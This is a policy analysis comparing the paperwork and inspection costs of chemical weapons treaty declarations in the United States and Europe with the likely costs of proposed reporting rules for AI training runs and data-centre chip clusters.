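The thresholds exempt many small producers entirely, but they are based on tonnage, not employees or sales. The general UDOC threshold is 200 tonnes, or about 440,000 pounds. A firm whose only product is near the bottom of Johnson's range, at a few thousand pounds a year, is far below that, while a firm that makes a million pounds of a single product is well above it, however few people it employs. A firm that makes only 50 tonnes of a phosphorus compound has to declare but makes too little for a routine inspection.

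A start-up can make up to 200 tonnes of most organic chemicals before it has to file anything, so the Convention is a poor example of a barrier to new competitors, though the start-up still has to find out that it is exempt. Rumsfeld's argument is stronger for trade secrets. OTA thought that small companies with expertise in a single process or market had the most to lose, and a large commodity producer is less likely to depend on one secret.

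### A specialty firm with 200 employees

This example assumes a firm about the size of Dixie, with 200 employees and one plant site. It files one UDOC declaration a year, and the OPCW inspects it once in ten years, more than twice as often as the average UDOC site. The table uses BIS's standard time for the form. It converts the average inspection cost in BIS's 2025 filing to hours at BIS's rate of $56.52 an hour.

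| Over ten years | Staff hours | Cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten UDOC declarations | 53 | $3,000 |
| One inspection | 211 | $11,900 |
| Total | 264 | $14,900 |
| Average per year | 26 | $1,490 |

The firm would pay about $7.50 per employee each year. A corporation with ten such sites and 20,000 employees would pay $14,900 a year, or about 75 cents per employee. The small firm would pay ten times as much per employee, which is consistent with Rumsfeld's argument, but the burden would still be very small.

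The work would be spread unevenly. If three people did everything for the inspection, each would lose about nine working days, most of them close together. A firm with only three process engineers might have to delay other projects. Its cost report would include the engineers' wages but probably not the value of the delayed work.

Under pessimistic assumptions, the firm also spends 200 hours finding out what the rules require, in line with Kevin Kearns's forecast, and pays Johnson's upper figure for the inspection, about $100,000 in 2025 dollars. The ten-year total then rises to about $114,000, or $57 per employee each year. A healthy firm could afford that, although a $100,000 bill in one year might be hard to pay.

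Losing a trade secret could cost the firm far more than the declarations and the inspection. If the firm's best process is worth $5 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it at each inspection adds an expected cost of $500 a year. A 1 in 100 chance adds $5,000 a year, more than three times the combined cost of the declarations and the inspection. The expected loss equals that combined cost if about one inspection in 335 leaks a secret of that value.

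Nobody knows how often inspections lead to leaks of trade secrets, and even a long record without a known leak would not establish the rate. If one inspection in 335 led to a leak, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of no leaks in 400 inspections. At 20 inspections a year, the United States would take 20 years to reach 400.

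## What European firms had to report and what they objected to

There are fewer cost figures for Europe than for the United States. Britain has counted its declarations and inspections every year since 1997, but its one early estimate of the cost to companies is hard to interpret. Germany did not quantify the cost of the extra duties it introduced in 2024. Industry's objections are easier to trace, because the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a federation of trade groups, presented them to the treaty's member states in 2008.

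### Who files in Britain

The table uses counts from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). An organisation that files in several classes appears in several columns.

| Year of filing | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | UDOCs | Reports of smaller quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 153 | Not collected |
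| 2004 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2013 | 1 | 19 | 5 | 93 | 291 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

The number of organisations declaring UDOCs has fallen by 57 per cent since 1998. The department does not explain why, but plant closures are a likely cause, since the treaty's thresholds have not changed. The only organisation making a Schedule 1 declaration is probably the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, where the OPCW inspected Britain's Schedule 1 facility in 2025. That leaves at most 75 organisations in the other classes, compared with nearly 500 UDOC sites in the United States.

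A much larger group reports quantities below the declaration thresholds. Any British organisation that makes, processes, consumes, imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical must report it, however small the amount. The same applies to making, importing or exporting a Schedule 3 chemical. In 2025, 253 organisations filed such a report, more than three times as many as made a full declaration.

Britain uses these reports for the national totals it sends to the OPCW. In the American PFIB example, the United States would report only 110 of the three sites' 370 kilograms. In Britain, sites X and Y would have to report their combined 220 kilograms, so the national total would be at least 330. The OPCW gets more complete information from Britain, but many more British companies have to do paperwork.

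The department's report doesn't give hours for this work, but they can be estimated roughly from the American standard times. The 66 UDOC declarations would take about 350 hours, and two Schedule 2 forms from each of nine organisations would take another 214. If each of the 253 reports of smaller quantities took 2.5 hours, like an American Schedule 3 form, together they would take about 630 hours, more than all the full declarations combined. At half an hour each, they would take about 130 hours. Even at 2.5 hours per report, the British total would be less than 1,200 hours a year, about a third of the American figure for declarations.

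Austrian law also goes beyond the treaty. One act on Jusline, an online collection of Austrian law, requires a report from anyone who acquires or stores more than 10 tonnes a year of a chemical on its third list. The treaty requires Schedule 3 declarations only from producers. If the Austrian list matches Schedule 3, a company that bought 12 tonnes of phosgene for its own use would have to report it under this act but not in the United States. A second Austrian act on Jusline also covers companies that acquire, possess or store listed chemicals without making any.

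### The £8 million estimate

In November 1995, the House of Commons debated the bill that became the Chemical Weapons Act. Phillip Oppenheim, a junior trade minister, told MPs that official assessments had originally put the cost to industry as high as £8 million (1995). He said officials had since simplified the "incredibly difficult and complicated" forms, according to Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates. He expected this to reduce the work significantly but gave no new figure.

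Oppenheim did not say whether the £8 million was a yearly or a one-off cost. Another minister explained in Hansard (1996) that departments had to show both kinds of cost, for a typical business and for all affected businesses, so the assessment itself probably separated them.

The figure looks far too high for declarations and inspections alone. At most 154 organisations filed declarations in 1997, so £8 million would have been about £52,000 each (1995), or roughly $82,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The American forecast of $2.54 million a year (1999) came to about $1,150 per expected respondent. British officials may have included the cost of new record systems, or of the time many other companies would spend finding out they had nothing to declare. They may also have overestimated, as American officials did.

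British industry supported the treaty despite the expected cost. The Chemical Industries Association, the main British trade group, warned MPs that companies' trade would suffer if Britain was not among the first 65 states to ratify. Britain's trade surplus in chemicals was about £4.5 billion in 1994. Adam Ingram, speaking for the Labour opposition, blamed the trade department for a delay of nearly three years. He said he had heard that Michael Heseltine, the department's former minister, had held the bill back because he disliked regulating industry.

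The Royal Society of Chemistry warned that the bill could seriously constrain research, because it required a licence to make, possess or use any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical. Some of these poisons are useful in the laboratory because they act so precisely. Oppenheim replied that the treaty limits the whole country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and that he saw no other honest way to keep within it. Britain now allows a few exemptions from licensing, partly to support medical research. In 2025 the government issued individual licences to 11 organisations, so few laboratories have to deal with this rule each year.

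### Germany's extra records

In Germany, the Foreign Office is the National Authority, and the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) deals with companies and escorts inspectors on routine visits. The government proposed new record-keeping duties in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023). It described Germany as one of the most frequently inspected member states and said the changes reflected what inspectors had come to expect.

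Under the bill, every declaring company must keep records of the data it reports. A Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 facility must also record every movement of its declared chemicals and of the substances that come immediately before and after them in the process, even if it does not have to declare those substances. At the end of each year it must write a summary that balances these movements and lists the remaining stock. When inspectors arrive, the company has three hours to produce the records and summaries for the last three years and the current one.

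A German plant that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must prepare a material balance annually, whether or not the OPCW inspects it. An American plant of the same size would need one only if it were inspected. The German plant must also keep its records for five years and can face a fine of up to €20,000 (2023) if they are missing or wrong.

The government acknowledged that this meant more work for companies but expected them to save time during inspections. It said the additional cost could not be quantified, so the bill contains no estimate in euros. It had discussed the risk of excessive work with the Verband der Chemischen Industrie, Germany's chemical industry association, but did not publish the association's view of the cost.

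Whether companies save time overall depends on how often inspectors visit. If they visit a plant every three years, they can use every annual summary it has prepared, but if they visit every ten years, they will never ask for most of the summaries. BAFA can still demand the latest one.

British figures suggest that the longer interval may be realistic. Since 1997, the OPCW has carried out 48 Schedule 2 inspections in Britain, where an average of 12 organisations a year have declared these chemicals. On average, each organisation was inspected once every seven years. From 2016 to 2025, the interval was between nine and ten years. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives a much shorter interval of three to four years, perhaps because its figure covers only sites large enough to be inspected.

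The bill also made some concessions to industry. Companies would have to tell the police about stolen chemicals but not about ordinary losses or rounding errors in their stock records. Several breaches of paperwork rules would no longer be crimes, only grounds for fines. Companies would still pay their own inspection costs unless the OPCW reimbursed them. The bill became law on 27 February 2024, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024).

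### Different limits for mixtures

Companies that trade across borders have to follow several countries' versions of the rules. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) made this one of its main complaints in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's second review conference in 2008. The ICCA's members represented about 80 per cent of world chemical production, and it worked from the Brussels address of Cefic, the European industry association. The ICCA also said that the industry had given the Convention its "full and unconditional support" since the negotiations, and that inspections had so far been practical and flexible.

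The ICCA complained that countries either had no rule for mixtures or set limits anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent. A company that sold the same product in ten countries might therefore have to check ten rules. The ICCA's paper gave no estimate of the time or money this took.

Different limits also mean that export and import figures don't match. Suppose a company exports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is half a Schedule 3 chemical. If its country counts mixtures that contain at least 30 per cent of the chemical, its government reports an export of 50 tonnes. If the buyer is in the United States, where the limit is 80 per cent, the American government reports no import. The OPCW then has a record of a 50-tonne export with no matching import.

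Officials need companies' help to explain discrepancies like the missing 50 tonnes, because companies hold the invoices. The German government wrote in 2023 that such discrepancies often came from different thresholds and concentration limits rather than from a company's mistake. Others arise when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. German companies had already been helping officials resolve these cases voluntarily, and the bill made their help compulsory. The government expected no significant extra cost for industry as a whole, but thought individual companies might have small extra costs.

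The ICCA's complaint was therefore still relevant 15 years later. If the company agreed to share its data, BAFA and the Foreign Office could contact the other country's authority directly instead of going through the OPCW. That may resolve discrepancies sooner, but it does not prevent them.

The ICCA also objected that more than half of the member states had not passed the laws the treaty requires, so some UDOC sites remained undeclared. Fewer than 40 per cent of member states had comprehensive laws by early 2004, according to GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004). A European company therefore had to do paperwork and host inspectors while a competitor elsewhere might do neither. The cost was small by American standards, but the ICCA regarded equal obligations for competitors as a condition of good regulation.

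### More visits to UDOC sites

The OPCW first inspected mainly the companies that handled scheduled chemicals and later turned to ordinary organic chemical plants, a change that is clear in Britain.

| Period | Schedule 2 inspections | Schedule 3 inspections | UDOC inspections | UDOC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| 2004–2014 | 23 | 3 | 45 | 63% |
| 2015–2025 | 11 | 0 | 47 | 81% |

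The OPCW had good reason to shift its attention. By 2003 it had inspected 351 of the 968 declared sites that made scheduled chemicals, or 36 per cent. GAO's totals imply that it had inspected only about 160 of the nearly 4,500 remaining commercial sites, less than 4 per cent. The OPCW thought some of those plants might pose a greater risk than other commercial sites.

The ICCA accepted UDOC inspections in principle and expected them to spread the burden more fairly, because earlier inspections had concentrated on the countries with the largest chemical industries. It asked the OPCW to choose sites by risk and to send inspectors who understood the business. It also wanted routine inspections to remain a way of building confidence. In its view, a government that suspected a violation should request a challenge inspection rather than make routine visits more intrusive.

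The OPCW now considers risk when it selects sites to inspect, which partly meets the ICCA's request. Countries with large chemical industries still receive a large share of inspections, as the German government's description of Germany shows. But these countries also have more declared sites, so a high national total does not mean that each company is inspected often.

British UDOC producers have been inspected slightly more often than American ones. From 2016 to 2025, the OPCW inspected 40 UDOC sites in Britain, where an average of 77 organisations declared UDOCs each year. That is one inspection per organisation about every 19 years, compared with 25 years for an American site. The pandemic lengthened the British interval, because the OPCW carried out only four of these inspections between 2020 and 2022. The comparison is rough, since one British organisation may own several sites.

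To limit disruption, the British government usually sends two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down to accompany the inspectors and help the company. The treaty lets inspectors work round the clock, but they keep to the site's normal hours as far as possible. The company has to provide a lockable room with power for computers, and preferably a telephone line for international calls. The room and telephone line cost little compared with the time staff spend on the visit. If each British inspection takes 211 hours of staff time, the estimate derived from American companies' bills, the three industrial inspections in 2025 took about 630 hours in all.

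### Sites with several owners

The treaty's negotiators drafted its rules in the 1980s, when a single company more often ran an entire site. By 2008, the ICCA said, many chemical companies operated in industrial parks, where a site manager provided services to several businesses but did not control their production. The manager might be unable to let inspectors into parts of the site.

Companies that shared a site handled declarations in two ways. Each could file its own, but this produced more forms and could leave out shared facilities such as waste treatment. Or they could sign contracts authorising the site manager to declare for everyone and arrange access. Setting up these contracts takes work that an estimate based on hours per form would not include.

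Germany's bill made both the property owner and the plant operator responsible for allowing an inspection and helping with it. The government did not want a private contract, or one party's ignorance of the treaty, to obstruct inspectors. This makes responsibility clearer for the authorities, but the companies still have to agree on who will do the work.

Mergers cause a similar problem. The ICCA said that reorganised companies often lost the employees who knew how to prepare declarations, could take years to combine their computer systems, and had to correct names and operators on their forms more often. A company that changes hands may therefore have to learn the rules again, which weakens the assumption that declarations become easier with practice.

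The ICCA was also concerned about computerised control rooms, where electronic data may be the only record of what a plant has made. This data can help a company prove that its declaration is correct, but the screens may also reveal its processes. The ICCA suggested that inspectors might need training to read the data. Training could help them finish the check sooner, but they would also understand more of what they saw.

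### Sampling and leaks

In 2008 the ICCA thought sampling still had too many unsolved problems to be a priority. The rules were unclear about how to handle samples safely, who would dispose of the waste, and what counted as passing the test. The ICCA wanted flexible procedures that let companies protect their secrets.

The OPCW has since used sampling at some British UDOC sites, including one in 2024 and one in 2025, out of nine inspected in those two years. Sampling was therefore more common there than at American sites in fiscal 2012. An inspection with sampling can have up to six inspectors instead of the usual two to four, so the company may need more staff to accompany them.

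The German bill settled some of the practical questions. The company takes the samples itself when the authorities ask, which gives it some control over the sampling. It must provide a suitable room for the analysis but does not have to build one, and can agree with BAFA to use a room nearby. If an inspection leaves questions unanswered, the company has to resolve them and may have to accept another visit.

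The industry had fewer problems with trade secrets than many American opponents of the treaty predicted. The ICCA reported in 2008 that no major problems had arisen with the OPCW's handling of confidential information. The German government said in 2023 that it knew of no damage from a breach of confidentiality since the treaty took effect. The German statement is stronger evidence than the first seven American companies could give after four months, because it covers 26 years in a heavily inspected country. Some thefts may still have gone unnoticed.

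German companies can also sue their government for harm that inspectors cause in the course of their work in Germany, and the bill explicitly extended this liability to breaches of confidentiality by OPCW staff. The government can then try to recover the money from the OPCW. A company would still have to prove the leak and its loss, but the OPCW's immunity would not block the claim.

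## How many AI companies would have to declare, and at what cost

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collects American chemical declarations, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on large training runs, in which an AI model learns from data, and on large clusters of AI chips. BIS believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It called all of them "well-resourced technology companies" and concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small firms (Federal Register, 2024).

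This is the closest any official source comes to arguing that AI declarations would be less burdensome than chemical ones because few companies would file them. Some supporters of an international agreement on AI also rely on how concentrated the industry is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its models, and proposes a global registry of computing power and identity checks on its buyers. These arguments are mainly about whether governments could find and control the chips. Even if governments could, each company might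 still have a lot of paperwork.

### Eight companies and 99 sites

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large fleets of data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The other obvious candidates for making declarations are the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

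| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used (median estimate) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

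Google and Meta appear in both groups, so the five hyperscalers and five laboratories are eight companies in total. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, would be a ninth. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the laboratories, so a rule that covered only the laboratories would miss it.

There are many more sites than companies. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 160 megawatts each. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. The five largest sites had 28 per cent of the total. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts.

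Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. If the missing sites were the same size as the listed ones, there would be about 215 worldwide, or between 125 and 330 given that range. The true number is probably higher, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first and smaller ones are harder to find. Epoch also concentrates on data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Coverage of Chinese sites is especially limited. They made up only three of the 86 sites that Epoch tracked in September, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*.

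Even 330 would be far fewer than the roughly 5,500 chemical sites that governments had declared by 2003. But all these counts depend on where the threshold is.

### What a lower threshold would add

BIS proposed to cover any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and a data-centre network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Epoch puts the speed of one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so a cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold.

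That was a large cluster at the time. In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. By late 2026 Colossus 2 had 1,475,000, so the same threshold was about 3 per cent of the largest site. A company could therefore have to file for a cluster much smaller than the largest ones. BIS expected to raise its thresholds as technology improved, which might have kept the number of filers down.

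The table converts several thresholds into power, using the 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent at the five largest sites.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Approximate IT power | Likely filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's usual minimum for its list | 79,000–123,000 | 100 megawatts when complete | About 99 known sites, including some smaller ones abroad |
| BIS proposal (2024) | 50,500 | 41–64 megawatts | Zero to 15 companies in 2024, probably more now |
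| 5,000 H100s | 5,000 | 4–6 megawatts | Probably hundreds of sites |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 16 | 13–20 kilowatts | Owners of about $500,000 of chips (2025) |

The figure of 5,000 chips comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They suggest that governments might exempt data centres with few chips, but warn that several sites of about this size could work together on one large training run. A state trying to evade an agreement would have good reason to split up its chips this way, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Nobody appears to have counted sites at exactly this threshold, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a separate database of more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers, which suggests there would be hundreds.

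The lowest threshold has a different purpose, which is to help halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A university department or a start-up could own this many chips. Many owners might move their chips into a monitored data centre instead of becoming a declared site themselves. Governments would still have to find those owners first, and the draft treaty lists mandatory reporting as one way to do so.

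Under Britain's chemical rules, more than three times as many organisations report small quantities as make a full declaration, which shows how a low threshold multiplies the number of filers. An AI threshold that exempted small clusters would avoid this but leave the gap that worries Scher and Thiergart.

Whether a company has to declare also depends on how the rule counts operations. An H100 performs roughly half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. A company with 75,000 H100s would be above the BIS threshold counting 8-bit operations and below it counting 16-bit ones, and the proposal did not specify which to use. Two companies with identical clusters could therefore have reached different conclusions, much as chemical companies do when countries set different limits for mixtures.

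### One site with several filers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The BIS proposal dealt with this by requiring reports both from anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a large enough cluster and from anyone who conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations. If a laboratory trained a large model on rented chips, the cloud company would have had to report the cluster, and the laboratory would have had to report the training run.

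This division makes sense because each company would report what it knows. A cloud company knows where its chips are and how many it has, but may not know what a customer is training. Epoch warns that laboratories and cloud companies often keep their arrangements secret, so it cannot always tell from outside who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. A declaration that named the customer would therefore contain confidential business information, even if it revealed nothing about the model.

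Ownership can also be complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data-centre developers or outside investors may own part of the computing equipment through a joint venture. Some hyperscalers rent chips from each other or from smaller cloud companies. For example, Meta has signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller companies and rents them out again.

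Suppose a property company owns a building, a small cloud company owns the chips inside it, Microsoft rents the chips, and a laboratory uses them to train a model. If all four have to declare, rather than only the owner of the chips, the government receives four forms instead of one and must work out that they describe the same chips to avoid counting them four times. The companies could appoint one to file for all four, as some chemical companies in industrial parks do, but they would need contracts that settled who was responsible for mistakes.

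Data-centre landlords could add many sites. QTS, which builds for hyperscalers and other tenants, had 33 data centres in the United States and 811 megawatts of active IT capacity in 2025, according to ABI Research. That is about 25 megawatts per data centre, so the average one would fall below the BIS threshold even if a single tenant filled it with AI chips. But if the threshold were 5 megawatts, QTS might have to ask tenants at most of its sites what equipment they had installed. It would not have to do this if only the owners of the chips had to file.

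Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require sellers of computing power to check who their customers are. A cloud company's work would then grow with its number of customers as well as its number of sites. The number of declaring companies would not reflect this extra work, because a company with thousands of customers would still count as one.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that its AI survey would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, but did not explain how it reached this figure. It had sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, so it may have had some evidence of how long companies took to answer, but it published none. It planned to collect the information under an existing approval for surveys of American industry, and said that the extra hours did not require a change to that approval's total hours.

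The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) divided the 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get an average of 333 hours each. Fifteen was the top of BIS's range, so this is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had been above the thresholds, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

BIS expected at most 15 technology companies to file, but it expected their filings to take 5,000 hours a year in total, 35 per cent more than the 3,698 hours it estimates for all American chemical declarations. At the rate BIS uses for chemical companies, $56.52 an hour (2025), the 5,000 hours would cost about $283,000, or $18,800 for each of 15 companies. Engineers and lawyers at an AI company probably cost more. At $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million and the average about $67,000.

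The difference probably comes mainly from the content of the survey. Under the executive order behind the proposal, owners of clusters would have had to report only the clusters' existence, location and total computing power, which is about as much as a UDOC declaration contains. Developers of powerful models would have had to report much more: their training activities, who held the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), how they protected both from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. A declaration limited to sites and chips should take much less than 333 hours, although BIS did not estimate the two parts separately.

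The timetable was also stricter than for chemicals. If a company had planned to acquire a large cluster in August 2026, it would have worked through these steps:

1. By 15 April, it tells BIS about the plan, because each notice covers the following six months.
2. By 15 July, it includes the plan again in its next notice.
3. By 15 October, it reports that it has acquired the cluster.
4. If it then has nothing more to report, it confirms this in each of the next seven quarters.

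One purchase could therefore lead to ten emails. Most would be short, but BIS would send questions after any notice of a reportable activity, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven to answer a request for clarification, unless BIS agreed to an extension. BIS could keep returning a reply until it was complete.

CCIA argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with quarterly reporting. It cited the industry's experience and the complexity of the questions but gave no estimate of its own, just as several opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had offered no calculation in 1997. As a trade group, CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but it could not check BIS's figure because BIS had not shown how it was calculated.

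CCIA's practical requests are more useful. It wanted yearly or half-yearly reports and 60 days to answer questions. It also asked BIS to let a company confirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating instead of describing it again, much like the "No Changes" form for UDOC sites. In its explanation of the rule, BIS did promise a "simple notification" for companies with nothing to update, but the text of the regulation mentioned only companies with no reportable activities, which CCIA reasonably found unclear.

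CCIA also asked for a list of activities that did not count as training, because BIS had defined the term to include any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Without such a list, a laboratory that often adjusts its models might have to keep checking whether an adjustment was large enough to report. To protect confidentiality, CCIA wanted a more secure way to submit answers than email and an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

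Other commenters wanted BIS to collect more information. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders. This would not necessarily give companies more forms to fill in, but it could lead officials to ask them more questions.

BIS had not finalised the proposal by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. The executive order behind it has since been repealed, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. Companies therefore never reported what quarterly filing cost them. The estimate of 5,000 hours is a forecast, like the 1999 one for chemical companies, and there are no later figures to check it against.

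### An illustration with 20 firms

The cost of a simpler declaration depends mainly on how long each form takes. Suppose 20 firms each have ten declared sites and file one declaration per site each year. If each declaration takes 11.9 hours, BIS's standard time for a Schedule 2 chemical declaration, the firms spend a total of 2,380 hours a year. The table shows how the total changes if they file every quarter, and then if each filing also takes ten times as long. All costs are calculated at $56.52 an hour.

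| Assumption | Hours per firm per year | Total hours | Total cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filing a year, 11.9 hours | 119 | 2,380 | $135,000 |
| Four filings a year, 11.9 hours each | 476 | 9,520 | $538,000 |
| Four filings a year, 119 hours each | 4,760 | 95,200 | $5.4 million |

These figures are not forecasts. The number of firms is an assumption, although the 200 sites are close to the 215 estimated from Epoch's coverage. The 11.9 hours is also an estimate, and nobody has timed an AI declaration. The calculation assumes that ten sites take ten times as long as one, but a company that used the same design for all ten could probably copy much of the first form.

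AI declarations would take less time than American chemical declarations in the lightest case, and about 26 times as much in the heaviest. Even the heaviest case would occupy only two or three full-time employees at each firm. Epoch estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a firm with ten 100-megawatt sites would have invested $38 billion. It would spend $269,000 a year on declarations, or about $7 per $1 million invested. If the work cost $200 an hour, the firm would spend $952,000 a year, or $25 per $1 million.

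A small owner would pay much more relative to the value of its chips. A start-up with $500,000 of chips would pay about $670, or 0.13 per cent of their value, to file one form a year that took 11.9 hours. A survey that took 333 hours would cost it $18,800, or nearly 4 per cent. BIS's point about well-resourced companies would not apply to such firms if the threshold were low enough to include them.

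The illustration leaves out inspections, which cost American chemical companies more than declarations do. Inspections under a strict AI treaty could be far more demanding than a visit of a few days. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to chips. If one employee had to accompany them day and night, each site would need 8,760 hours of staff time a year, and 200 sites would need about 1.75 million. At BIS's rate, this would cost $99 million a year (2025), more than 18 times the heaviest case for declarations. Inspectors might not need an escort at all hours, but even much less escorting could take more staff time than declarations.

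### When the site keeps changing

If fewer firms have to declare, the total burden falls, but the burden on each remaining firm does not. A hyperscaler with ten data centres still has to describe all ten, however many other companies are exempt. Each firm's burden could even rise, because officials overseeing 15 companies have time to ask long questions, while officials overseeing hundreds need short forms they can process quickly. BIS's estimates fit this pattern, at 5.3 hours for a full UDOC declaration and at least 333 hours a year for each AI company.

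AI sites also change faster than most chemical plants, which may stay within the same production range for years. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power every seven months. Companies have built working data centres on empty land in less than two years.

Those rates describe a series of record-breaking sites, not data centres in general. But individual sites have grown quickly too. Colossus 1 went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. By February, a yearly declaration filed in September would have covered only half of the site's computing capacity.

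Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 6 November. Epoch's figure later that month was about a third higher. Epoch did not explain the increase, which may reflect better evidence rather than new equipment. The ranking also projected that the Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, would grow from 1,037 megawatts to 1,925 by 2028. A site like this might need a new declaration at each stage of construction.

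Customers can also change. SpaceX built up its data centres and then began renting part of them to Anthropic and Google. If a declaration had to name each site's users, a new contract could require a correction even if the company had added no chips.

As computing power grows, more training runs also become reportable. At full theoretical speed, a cluster exactly at BIS's threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of that speed, a rough allowance for practical losses, it would need 29 days. Also at 40 per cent, all the chips in Colossus 2 could do the same work in about a day. A laboratory would rarely give a whole site to one run, but with that much computing power it could still conduct several reportable runs in a quarter. Under a fixed threshold, its paperwork would increase even if the number of laboratories did not.

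Governments can reduce this problem by changing the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already update the training threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. A higher threshold would exempt smaller training runs and clusters, but more efficient training methods let companies build capable models with less computing power. Regulators might therefore want to lower the threshold for safety reasons while companies ask them to raise it.

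Broad ranges would help more with sites. If a form asked only whether a data centre had between 100,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 1 could have doubled in size without leaving the range. Even a site that doubled every seven months would take nearly two years to grow tenfold. The company would still have to report new sites and new owners, but it could confirm most other sites with a short form. An inspector would learn less from a range than from an exact chip count, and a government trying to enforce a strict limit on training would probably not accept a range.

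## Whether existing telemetry would make AI declarations cheaper

Data centres record much of what their machines do. Cloud companies charge for computing time, so they need to know who used which chips and for how long, and their engineers watch power draw and network traffic to catch faults. If a government wanted the same facts, a declaration might be little more than a copy of what the company already has. That argument depends on four claims:

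1. Operators already record the relevant facts.
2. Their records match what the declaration asks for.
3. Extracting the facts is cheap.
4. The government can rely on what it receives.

If the second or third claim is wrong, companies have more work to do. If the fourth is wrong, the declaration may still be cheap to prepare, but somebody has to pay to check it.

### What operators already record

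Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for the first claim in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They interviewed people in the industry and read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. These companies already collect customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer rents, the hours it runs, and the power use and network traffic of each cluster. Some also record how busy each chip is. The companies do not normally keep or inspect customers' code or data.

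Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud company could use these records to estimate how much computing a customer had done. It could probably also tell a large training run from inference, which means running a finished model for users. It could not tell what data the customer had trained on or whether they had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

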